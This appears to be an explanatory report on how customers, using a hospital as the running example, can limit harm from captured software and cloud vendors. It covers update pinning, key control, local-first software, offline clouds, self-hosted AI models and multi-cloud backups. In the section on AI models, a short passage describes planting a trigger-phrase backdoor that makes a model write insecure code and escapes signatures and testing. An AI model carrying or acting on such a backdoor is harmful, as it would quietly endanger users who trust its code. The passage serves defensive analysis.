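| Comparison of the archive with the repository | The extra script |
| Review of every file in the repository | Possibly the hidden code in the test files |

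Even comparing the release archive with the repository might not have raised suspicion, because archives for projects like xz routinely contain generated scripts that are missing from the repository. If distributors had always built from the repository, the attacker would have had to put the malicious script there, where a second reviewer could have seen it. But the project had very few active maintainers, and one of them was the attacker.

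Andres Freund, an engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, while investigating why remote logins to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. Few stable systems had installed a bad release by then. Pixel owners face the same limit. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* says that Google audits the code before each release for backdoors in outside components, so an owner who finds an image in the log learns only that Google approved it.

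### AI models

An AI model is largely a set of files containing billions of numbers, so a developer can hash and sign it like any other software. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that does this and can record the signature in Sigstore's log. A hospital that downloads a signed model can confirm that nobody altered it on the way.

Outsiders can't tell from the signature how the model behaves. Someone who captured the training process could teach a model to write insecure code whenever a request contained a certain phrase, and the developer would then sign that model as usual. Outsiders can't find the phrase by reading the model's weights, the way they might find a suspicious line in source code. Testing would probably miss the behavior unless a tester happened to use the phrase.

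Rebuilding the model to check it is also impractical. Outsiders would have to train it again from the same data, which developers rarely publish. For a large model, this would cost many millions of dollars and usually wouldn't produce an identical file, because thousands of processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

Customers of a hosted model can check even less, because they receive only its answers. They can't tell whether they are getting the same model and standing instructions as everyone else. Attestation like Apple's could partly fix this if the public list covered the model and its instructions as well as the server software. Providers often run several versions at once to compare them, so they would have to list each one.

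## What can customers refuse, delay or override on their own?

Few customers can inspect what a vendor sends them, but many can refuse it, delay it or keep operating without it. This power, known as a local override, may cover changes to a customer's software, access to its data or control of its equipment. An override stops a captured vendor only if something the vendor cannot control enforces it, and many of the overrides that large vendors offer are settings in the vendors' own systems.

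### Holding back a change

Suppose the hospital with 5,000 laptops buys its patient records program from an outside vendor, and an intruder at the vendor releases a malicious update with a valid signature. The result depends on how the hospital accepts changes.

| Method | How it works | What happens to the malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The hospital stays on one version until it chooses another | It stays out until the hospital moves to that version |
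| Update deferral | The hospital accepts each version a set number of days after release | It arrives late, unless the vendor withdraws it first |
| Pull-based deployment | The hospital's machines fetch updates, and the vendor has no login to them | It waits until the machines next fetch |
| Local admission rule | The hospital's machines refuse software that fails a test | It passes a test for the vendor's signature, but not a check against a list of files the hospital has approved |

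Delaying an update protects a customer because problems can show up first among those who install it earlier. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file of July 2024 after 78 minutes, so a two-hour delay would have spared a customer the crash. The delay would have to be far longer to protect against a quiet attacker. SolarWinds' customers began installing the tampered updates in the spring of 2020, and nobody exposed the attack until December.

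Pulling updates doesn't help much by itself, since a machine that fetches the newest version every night will install a bad one by morning. Its main benefit is that the vendor holds no passwords for the hospital's machines, so an intruder at the vendor can't log in and run whatever commands they like.

Windows is moving towards Windows Baseline Security Mode, which runs only properly signed programs, services and drivers unless an administrator approves an exception, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026). This should keep out a lot of ordinary malware, but not an update that a captured vendor has signed.

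Pinning also has a gap, because a program's components may keep changing while the program itself stays the same. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated past installations of packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. As the researchers expected, pinning the packages a project uses directly made upkeep more work. In projects with many indirect components, it also increased exposure to malicious updates, because of how npm chooses versions.

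The hospital also has to find every route by which changes arrive. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Microsoft began sending updates for Defender for Endpoint, its security product for companies, separately from the monthly Windows update. On machines that have changed over, holding back the monthly update no longer holds back updates to the security product.

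### CrowdStrike's controls after 2024

A month after its outage, CrowdStrike promised customers more control over its rule files, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. Customers could already choose which version of the program to run. By default a machine runs the second-newest version, which Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* describes as usually not much more than 30 days old.

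The rule files now have similar settings. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* documentation divides them into four categories. For each one, a customer can take new files early, take them at general release, or wait up to 72 hours after that. The hospital could therefore give new rules to twenty test laptops first and to its intensive care unit a day later. Customers can also pause three of the categories indefinitely. They can't pause the fourth, system-critical content, but they can apparently pin it to a fixed version, which has much the same effect.

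These settings are a sensible response to the 2024 accident. They do much less against capture, because CrowdStrike's platform stores the policy and CrowdStrike's software on each laptop applies it. Someone who controlled the platform could set every customer's delay to zero. An intruder with the hospital's login could instead pause the rapid-response category, so that new rules against the attack never arrived. CrowdStrike does not appear to have published how many customers use the settings, so it is hard to say how much of its fleet they protect, even from accidents.

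### A veto in the vendor's console

Microsoft offers a similar choice in Windows Autopatch, its cloud service for managing updates. *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* announced that, from September 2026, customers could require manual approval for each type of update, including urgent ones released outside the monthly schedule. Because the approval is a setting in Microsoft's cloud, someone who captured that service could presumably approve an update on every customer's behalf.

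The hospital could instead run its own update server, which would offer its laptops only the updates that staff had approved. A malicious update would then reach the laptops only if staff approved it. But Microsoft stopped adding features to its own product of this kind in 2024 and promotes the cloud service as faster. Autopatch customers deploy updates more than 40% faster than customers who manage updates on their own servers, according to Microsoft figures in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026).

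Even a hospital with its own update server might let a security product receive instructions directly from the product's vendor. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reported that a Defender update in spring 2026 mistook two root certificates for malware and removed them from customers' machines. Root certificates tell a computer which certificate authorities to trust. A later update restored them, and the damage seems to have been small. A captor could use the same route to quarantine the hospital's records program. The hospital could block the route at its firewall, but its laptops would then also miss new protections.

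### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft has also tried to limit the harm a security product can do after an update arrives. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a platform on which such products run as ordinary programs instead of inside the kernel. The platform became generally available in Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

Windows itself now monitors files, processes and certain other parts of the system, and notifies the security product of relevant events. The product applies its rules and can send Windows a request to block the activity. If a rule causes problems during startup, Windows has ways to recover, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*.

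Most customers will wait for this. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike in early 2027. CrowdStrike regards the platform as an addition to its kernel protections, not a replacement. Microsoft has not banned security products from the kernel.

A faulty rule file should crash fewer whole machines under this design, but customers gain no new power to refuse the file. A captured security vendor could still make its product block legitimate programs, since the product is built to block programs. IlSoftware.it points out that detection will depend more on a central component of Windows. That would make Microsoft's control plane a somewhat more valuable target.

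### Keeping the provider out of the data

Customers can also try to control who reads their data. Cloud providers normally encrypt what they store, but they usually hold the keys too. With Google's External Key Manager, the customer keeps the master key on a system outside Google. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. Google encrypts a file with a data key.
2. The hospital's key system encrypts that data key with the master key, and Google stores the result beside the file.
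3. When a doctor opens the file, Google sends the encrypted data key to the hospital's system.
4. The hospital's system decides whether to decrypt the data key and return it.

If the hospital refuses at the fourth step, neither Google nor a government that compels Google can read the stored file. The refusal works even if the provider is captured, because the hospital's own equipment enforces it.

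Holding its own keys doesn't let a hospital protect data that is already in use. Google's machines need the decrypted file while the doctor is working on it, and an intruder in control of them could copy it then. Google can attach a reason to each request for a key, but an intruder who had captured the requesting system might supply a routine one. A limit on the number of keys released would be harder to get around. If each file had its own data key and the hospital's system released at most 5,000 keys an hour, an intruder would need 200 hours to open a million files. However, a whole disk or database may have a single data key, so one approved request would open all of it.

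The key also does nothing to stop deletion. Someone who can't read the files can still destroy them.

Holding the master key has considerable drawbacks for the hospital. If it loses the key and has no copy, neither it nor Google can recover the data. The data is also unavailable whenever the key system is down. If Google's service and the hospital's key system each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the hospital can expect to be without its files for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. The hospital could keep Google from ever reading its files by encrypting them before upload, but Google could then no longer search them or scan them for viruses.

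Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let customers approve or refuse access to their data by the provider's own staff. For example, if a Microsoft engineer needs to look inside a hospital's damaged mailbox, the engineer requests access, a Microsoft manager approves the request, and the hospital can then refuse it. In Microsoft 365, the request expires if the hospital doesn't answer within 12 hours.

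Requiring customer approval for support access lets a customer, such as a hospital, refuse curious or careless support staff, and it keeps a record of each visit. But the provider's software enforces the refusal, so an intruder who bypasses the support process doesn't need approval. The group that read government email in 2023, for example, used forged tokens and got in through the same route as ordinary users. Customer Lockbox for Azure also makes exceptions for emergencies, such as a major outage, and for legal demands for data, so customers can't use it to block a government order.

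### Working by hand

A person at a machine can sometimes overrule the center. On 23 December 2015, intruders used stolen logins to operate the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened circuit breakers, which cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and damaged the companies' remote-control equipment. Staff restored power within several hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

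The intruders could not prevent this because a breaker's handle moves the breaker without going through the control system. Many newer devices have no such handle. A stop button on a hospital's infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, is an override if it cuts power to the motor. If it only sends a message to the pump's software, a hostile update could stop the button from working.

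Laptops fall somewhere in between. On each one, the hospital can keep an administrator account that doesn't need the identity provider. An erase command from the device management console would probably finish before anyone had signed in, so the account is more useful for repairs than for defense. It may also still depend on a central directory. Companies usually give the account a different password on every laptop, and Microsoft's tool for this stores the passwords in the company's directory. When the directory is down, nobody can look them up, and an intruder who controls it can read them all.

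Staff can work manually only if they remember how. If 2,000 of the hospital's staff each did two one-hour drills with paper charts a year, the drills would take 4,000 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Paper is also slower and more prone to error than a records program, which can warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs.

### The case against a local veto

A customer who can refuse a malicious update can also refuse a necessary one. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Attackers also use unpatched machines to reach other victims.

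Customers often delay updates. In a sample of companies whose machines Microsoft examined in August 2026, fewer than half of the devices had that month's fixes after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked them after four, according to OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026). These figures are the nearest thing to public data on how customers use their freedom to delay updates, but they don't separate administrators who chose to wait from those who forgot, or from devices that were not in use.

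Computers that go without updates for longer accumulate many more known flaws. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 for most users in October 2025. Windows 10 computers have an average of 1,903 known flaws each, compared with 652 for Windows 11, according to figures from the software company Lansweeper, cited in Help Net Security's *The Windows 10 hangover is becoming a security problem* (2026). Attackers are known to exploit 2.4% of the Windows 10 flaws, or about 46 per machine. Healthcare and pharmaceutical companies have the largest share of Windows 10 devices, partly because specialized equipment is hard to upgrade.

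AI has made delaying security fixes more dangerous. OKdiario reports an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude Mythos Preview studied fixes for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, without the source code. In less than six hours it had written programs that exploited 18 of the flaws to crash a machine. Within 17.8 hours it had built eight complete attacks that gave full control of a machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each. These attacks only work for someone who already has limited access to the machine.

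Microsoft now advises companies to delay security updates by less than three days and to block machines that lack them from company systems, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* (2026). A doctor whose laptop missed an update might then be unable to open patient records.

Some vendors send out changes without involving the customer. Elastic, a security company, automatically writes and distributes rules against vulnerable drivers, which attackers install to disable security software. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) explains that customers don't need to install an update or change any settings, because attackers learn of such a driver on the day it becomes public.

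The argument for a short wait before installing updates is that attackers use few of the flaws that vendors fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, and only one was already under attack. By then, 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Companies often test updates before installing them, and such large batches strain the staff who do it. But these figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and AI may shorten the time between a fix's release and attackers' first use of the flaw.

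Customers can't easily take the urgent fixes and leave the rest, because Windows combines them in one monthly update. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery*, Microsoft can sometimes use Known Issue Rollback to undo a single bad change and keep the other protections. That reduces the need to refuse a whole update after an accident.

The hospital is probably safer delaying updates to most of its laptops by a day or two than by a month, because it is much more likely to face an attacker using a known flaw than a captured vendor. A few machines that must not stop, such as those in intensive care, could wait longer behind a firewall that limits what can reach them.

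Recalls are harder to reconcile with a customer's veto over updates. If the vendor discovers that one version of its program calculates drug doses wrongly, a hospital pinned to that version will go on using it until somebody reads the warning. The vendor could keep the right to switch off the faulty feature without the hospital's consent, but need that consent to install new code. Anyone who captured the vendor could still disable the dose calculator in every hospital at once.

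## What keeps working when the vendor's servers are cut off or hostile?

If someone who has captured a vendor switches off a hospital's dose calculator, staff can keep using it only if the hospital has its own working copy of the program and data. Some software is designed to work this way, and a hospital can also run a small cloud or an AI model in its own building. But many products that work offline still need the vendor to synchronize copies, confirm licences or deliver security fixes. Customers with their own copies are therefore better protected against an outage of the vendor's servers than against malicious changes sent from them.

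### Local-first software

In most cloud programs, such as Google Docs, the official copy of a document is on the vendor's server, and the user's computer holds only a temporary one. Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Local-first software*, an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, proposed the reverse. The main copy stays on the user's device, and servers hold secondary copies that help devices exchange changes. The essay lists seven ideals:

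1. The program responds immediately, because it doesn't wait for a server.
2. People can work on the same data from several devices.
3. The program works without a network and synchronizes later.
4. Colleagues can edit together as easily as in the best cloud programs.
5. The data and the program remain usable after the vendor has gone.
6. Servers that store a copy hold only encrypted data, which they can't read.
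7. No company can lock users out of their work.

The last ideal addresses a problem that has occurred in practice. In October 2017, for example, an automated system at Google wrongly flagged some documents as abusive and locked several users out of them.

None of the technologies that Kleppmann and colleagues surveyed met all seven of their ideals for local-first software. Git, which programmers use to track changes to source code, came closest, because each programmer keeps a full copy of the project. But it can't merge edits as people type, and it handles most non-text formats poorly.

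### Merging two copies without a server

Two people who edit the same document offline end up with different copies. The simplest remedy is to keep only the copy saved last, but that loses the other person's work, as *A Conflict-Free Replicated JSON Datatype* (2016) points out. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, stores data so that a program can combine the copies automatically.

A counter is one of the simplest examples. Two nurses record flu vaccinations on separate laptops. Each laptop stores one count for vaccinations entered on laptop A and another for those entered on laptop B, and adds them to get the total. A laptop may increase only its own count. When the laptops reconnect to each other, they compare copies and keep the larger value of each count.

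| Copy | Entered on A | Entered on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both laptops, before the outage | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Laptop A, after 2 more vaccinations | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Laptop B, after 4 more vaccinations | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Both laptops, after merging | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The result is right, since 8 + 2 + 4 = 14. Keeping only the last saved copy would have given 10 or 12. The laptops can exchange copies twice, or in any order, and still get 14. They can also do this without the internet, over Bluetooth or with a USB stick.

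CRDTs also exist for lists and text. If one nurse adds a task to a list while another ticks off the first task, the merged list includes both changes. If they enter different bed numbers for the same patient, the program keeps both and leaves the choice to a person.

Some tasks need a connection no matter what rule the software uses to merge offline changes. If one vial of a drug is left, two offline laptops can each assign it to a different patient, and nobody will notice until the laptops synchronize.

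The rule in the example also assumes that no laptop has been compromised. If an intruder on laptop B changes A's number to a million, every other laptop will keep the larger value. Each laptop could sign its own number to prevent this. Permissions are harder, because two offline administrators might each remove the other's access, and the program then needs a rule for which removal takes effect. Researchers are still working on ways to prove such rules correct, as in *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026).

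### Running, synchronizing and updating

People may need a vendor's servers to use a product at all, to share changes between devices, or to get updates and renew a licence. The table shows these three kinds of dependence separately for four products. The first three rows draw on the 2019 essay.

| Product | Use without the vendor | Synchronizing without the vendor | What the vendor still controls |
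|---|---|---|---|
| Google Docs in a browser | Little or none | No | The program, the documents and access to both |
| Dropbox folder on a laptop | Yes | Only by moving the files to another service | Updates to the Dropbox program |
| Git with the hosting service GitHub | Yes | Yes, through another server | The hosted copy |
| AI model on the customer's own server | Yes | Nothing to synchronize | New versions |

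Many products that call themselves local-first still rely on central servers for login, backup or synchronization, according to *Local-first software* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 2024 Kleppmann described the seven local-first ideals as a gradient rather than a checklist.

Licence checks can stop a program some time after the vendor's servers are cut off. If the program confirms its subscription every 30 days, a hospital has between zero and 30 days before the program stops, or 15 on average. A captured vendor could also refuse the next check.

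A hostile synchronization server can do more harm than an absent one because it can delete its own copy or send false changes, including deletions, which each laptop would merge like any others. If the laptops encrypt and sign every change, the server can't read or forge them, but it can still withhold some. Two wards might then see different lists, much as a malicious transparency log can show different records to different clients. The vendor could also send a malicious program update, which could read the data after decryption.

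### Clouds without a connection

Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which has no connection to outside networks, for customers who want cloud features without any link to the provider. According to Google, it has a local control plane and never needs to contact Google's public cloud. This separates it from the provider more fully than most of the sovereign clouds described earlier. If a hospital ran one, someone who captured Google's main control plane could not send it commands. An intruder who captured the local control plane could, but would reach only that hospital.

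The customer still depends on Google for software and for equipment, because Google doesn't let customers install the system on their own hardware. To install the software, staff download it on a connected machine, copy it to a portable disk and verify its checksum. This catches damage during copying, but not a malicious release if the checksum comes from the same captured source as the file.

In February 2026, Microsoft launched versions of its Azure cloud and office software that can run without a connection to its servers (Microsoft, 2026). The office package consists of Exchange, SharePoint and Skype for Business servers, which Microsoft plans to support until at least 2035, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Local Reaches GA With Azure Local*. Customers get email, document sharing and calls, but in older products than most Microsoft customers now use.

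Sources disagree about how well the disconnected Azure product works. Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t* argued that it lacked important features and could not be truly disconnected at large scale. Microsoft later announced that Azure Local, the product's foundation, could grow to thousands of machines and supported fully disconnected sites. Two weeks before the launch, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward had made a narrower claim to British MPs, that Azure Local could "run disconnectedly over a period of time for certain types of workload", according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). A customer should probably disconnect a test system for several weeks before relying on either claim.

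### AI models on the customer's own machines

A hospital can also run an AI model itself if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Nobody can then switch off the model or alter its files remotely. The June 2026 order that cut Anthropic's customers off from two hosted models for about three weeks would not have stopped a model running on a hospital's own computers. A hospital could instead switch to another company's hosted model, which the next section covers.

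The best models with published weights trail the best hosted ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimated the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025.

Other measurements suggest that open models lag further behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using both public and private tests, concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, perhaps because developers train their models on similar questions. If the same were true of Epoch's four-month estimate, the gap would be seven or eight months. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, adds that these indexes test models in simple setups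 instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use, so the gap in everyday work may be different.

The main hardware constraint is memory. A model with 120 billion weights needs about 120 gigabytes at one byte per weight, or about 60 if the hospital rounds the weights to half a byte, which can make answers slightly worse. The table gives the approximate sizes of three models and their scores on Epoch AI's index. The two Qwen scores are for versions hosted by their developer, Alibaba. GPT-5.5, which is available only as a hosted model, scored 158.

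| Model | Weights | Score | Memory at one byte each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 120 billion | 141 | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | 35 billion | 145 | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, February 2026 | 397 billion | 146 | 397 GB | 199 GB |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the three models may be wrong, but the smallest seems to do about as well as much larger ones. At half a byte per weight, it would fit on a single workstation graphics card. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires at least fifteen 96-gigabyte cards.

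These figures cover only the weights. The server also needs memory for each conversation, and the hospital has to buy enough capacity for its busiest hour. Hosted services spread that cost over many customers.

### Maersk's missing directory, 2017

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya made computers unusable at companies around the world. It reached its first victims through the update servers of a Ukrainian accounting program, which the attackers had hijacked.

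After the NotPetya attack, the Danish shipping company Maersk found backups of almost all its servers, three to seven days old, but none of its domain controllers, which store the user directory and control access to systems. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which copied their data to one another so that any one could stand in for the rest, according to TimeMachineGo's *Sobering Account of the NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018), which quotes WIRED. This arrangement would have handled the failure of a few controllers, but NotPetya wiped all that were online.

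One Maersk domain controller in Ghana survived the NotPetya attack because a power cut had already taken it offline. The office's connection was so slow that sending the several hundred gigabytes of data to the recovery team in England would have taken days. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). The attack cost Maersk at least $250 million, according to Bekker's *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (2018).

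Maersk was lucky, though perhaps less than it seems. If each of 150 controllers is offline 0.5% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one is offline at any moment is about 53%. A company can do much better by planning for an attack, for example by keeping two disks and connecting them on alternate Sundays, just long enough to copy the directory. An attack that destroyed everything online would then leave a copy no more than about a week old. If an intruder had added a hidden account months earlier, both copies would contain it, so staff would have to review the accounts before restoring either one.

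### The prosecutor's email, 2025

On 6 February 2025, US President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

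Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The reply did not settle who had disconnected Khan. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft would not explain what it meant by "disconnection", and the court declined to answer.

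In February 2026 Milward was more definite with the British MPs, telling them that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. Microsoft then apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy in his evidence and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company went back to its earlier wording.

The two versions may both be partly true. Microsoft may have told the court that it could no longer serve Khan, and the court's administrators may then have closed his account to protect everyone else's. Either way, Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, while the court remained a paying customer.

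In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would switch from Microsoft's software to openDesk, a set of open-source office programs backed by Germany's interior ministry, according to The Stack. To prepare for further sanctions, the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by 25 September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

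Nobody can withdraw the licence for a version of open-source software that the court already has, but someone still has to run it. *Америка бьет по Европе* (CNews, 2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, also dropped the court as a customer, and attributes such withdrawals to fear of US sanctions. A European supplier can be vulnerable to American pressure if it has American customers, banks or suppliers.

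On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole. American companies may not deal with the court after 180 days unless it meets US demands, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Temporary licences allow some services, including email and web hosting, to continue until April 2027. The court therefore has about six months to find out which of its remaining systems depend on an American company.

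### What does independence cost?

Customers who keep the main copy of their data must also protect it. Kleppmann and colleagues acknowledge that users would have to maintain backups and guard against ransomware, and they doubt that most people could run their own servers. A hospital with an IT department could, but it would need staff who can repair the system at night without the vendor's help.

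Local copies may also be less private than the essay suggests. A writer's laptop holds only the writer's own drafts, but a ward's laptop would hold other people's medical records and could be stolen. A hospital could limit the harm by saving only a list of each ward's current patients, with their medicines and allergies, perhaps once an hour. In an outage, staff would lose at most an hour of changes to the information they need most.

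Security fixes arrive later too. If staff carry updates into an air-gapped cloud once a month, each fix waits about 15 days on average. The missing connection keeps out many attackers who would exploit an unpatched flaw, but not a dishonest employee or an infected USB stick. A flaw in an AI model's behaviour may last even longer, because the developer can't correct copies that customers have already downloaded.

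Most offline programs also run on somebody else's operating system. In most countries, iPhone users can install apps only through Apple's App Store, so Apple can stop new installations of a local-first notes program, and someone who captured the store might be able to send out an altered version that could read notes the synchronization server never could. Windows updates pose the same risk on laptops. If the hospital switched to Linux, it would no longer depend on Microsoft, but it would depend on whoever signs the Linux updates and would have to check that its medical software still works.

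## Does a second cloud or a second AI model provider help?

A hospital that can't run everything in its own building can still avoid depending on one supplier. A second cloud provider protects well against losing data or service, as long as the two providers don't share a weakness, but it gives an intruder a second place to steal the data from. A second AI model provider helps when one model becomes unavailable, but much less when a model gives wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

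### Three ways to use a second cloud

Suppose the hospital's records program runs on 20 servers in one cloud and holds 50 terabytes of data.

The cheapest arrangement is a nightly backup, in which the hospital copies the day's changes to a second provider. If the first cloud fails, staff rent servers from the second, restore the data and start the program. Moving 50 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.6 days.

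A standby is faster because a copy of the database always runs on a couple of small servers at the second provider and receives each change within seconds. In an emergency, staff start the other servers there, which works only if the provider has enough free machines.

The most expensive arrangement is to run the whole program in both clouds at once, with enough servers in each to handle the full load. If one cloud fails, the other takes over its users.

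The table gives rough monthly costs on top of the $11,000 the hospital already pays in this example. The estimates are based on $500 a server, two cents to store a gigabyte, nine cents to send a gigabyte out of the first cloud, and 1% of the data changing each day.

| Pattern | Extra cost a month | Time to resume work | Changes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup elsewhere | $2,350 | Several days | Up to a day |
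| Standby | $3,350 | An hour or more | Seconds to minutes |
| Both at once | $12,350 | Minutes or less | Few or none |

In the first two patterns, data transfer is the largest item, at $1,350 a month, and the first full copy costs another $4,500. Staff can cost more, because two clouds have different consoles, permission systems and faults to learn, and one extra engineer at $150,000 a year adds $12,500 a month. The hospital also has to avoid features that only one cloud offers, or build and test two versions of its program.

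If the program runs in both clouds and they lose contact with each other, they can assign the same last vial of a drug to different patients, as two offline laptops can. The program can prevent this by waiting until both clouds confirm each change, but then a failure of either cloud stops the work. Engineers usually solve this with a third site that breaks ties, which adds to the cost.

### Leaving a cloud under the EU Data Act

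The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to change providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice, and it normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than its own costs for switching, and from that date it may charge nothing.

The ban covers customers who leave. A hospital that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay for the data it sends between them, but only what the transfer costs the provider. The law may therefore reduce this charge, the largest in a standby's bill, but it doesn't remove it. It also doesn't cover the cost of rewriting a program that depends on one cloud's special features.

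These rules work best against a provider that raises its prices or lets its service decline. A hospital whose provider has been captured can't wait 30 days for its data, so it needs to already have a copy elsewhere.

### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members, kept duplicates of its Google Cloud systems in two places to protect against an outage. In early May 2024 the deletion of its subscription removed both, and members could not see their accounts for about a week. UniSuper and Google Cloud said in a joint statement that a mistake in setting up the fund's private cloud had led to the deletion.

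Google later explained that one of its operators had left a field blank in the internal tool used to create the private cloud. The tool therefore set a fixed one-year term, and Google's system automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning, because the system sent warnings only when a customer asked for a deletion.

The duplicates failed because one command could reach both of them. UniSuper also had backups with another provider, which Google's tool could not delete. According to the joint statement, these limited the data loss and sped up the recovery. Google later said that backups in its own storage service, which the deletion had not touched, had also helped. It also said that both duplicates were in one region, whereas the joint statement had referred to two geographies. It is therefore uncertain how much the second provider contributed, but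 UniSuper could not have known in advance which of Google's services a faulty command would spare.

If an intruder in Google's control plane had sent the same deletion on purpose, UniSuper's backups at its other provider would still have survived, but they would not have survived an intruder with a UniSuper administrator's login that worked at both providers.

### Two providers are harder to stop and easier to rob

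Suppose each provider has a 5% chance in a given year of being captured by someone who can read and delete everything it holds. If the captures are independent, the chance that both providers are captured is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If both hold a full, readable copy of the hospital's records, the hospital is 20 times less likely to lose them than with a single provider, but nearly twice as likely to have them stolen.

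The hospital can change this by choosing what each provider holds.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the data | Chance that an intruder can read it |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 5% |
| Readable copies at two providers | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Readable copy at one, encrypted copy at the other | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two shares, both needed to read | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three shares, any two needed to read | 0.725% | 0.725% |

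In the third row, the hospital encrypts the backup and keeps the key itself, so whoever captures the second provider can't read the data. This is cheap and probably the right choice for most customers, as long as they don't lose the key.

The last two rows use the method by which three directors can share a signing key. With two shares, the hospital adds a random number to each number in a file, then stores the random numbers at one provider and the totals at the other. Neither provider can read the file, but losing either share destroys it. With three providers, where any two shares are enough to recover the file, an intruder must capture two providers to read or destroy the data, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. This protects only stored files, because a computer has to combine the shares to work on a record, and an intruder on that computer can read the result.

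As with two approvers, a common cause would account for most of the risk. A 1% chance of one event that captures both providers raises the chance of losing two copies from 0.25% to about 1.25%. A hospital creates this risk itself if it signs in to both clouds through one identity provider or updates both with one release tool.

### What two suppliers can have in common

The outages of autumn 2026 exposed shared dependencies that customers could hardly have seen beforehand. Exchange Online failed on 12 November after a dormant defect overloaded Microsoft's gateways, and the connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants search a customer's Microsoft 365 email and calendar failed with it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that Anthropic's tools for mail, calendar and search returned errors for many requests. *Microsoft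 outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that new connections might not work. An office that paid for both assistants could still ask either one questions, but might not have been able to search its mail through either.

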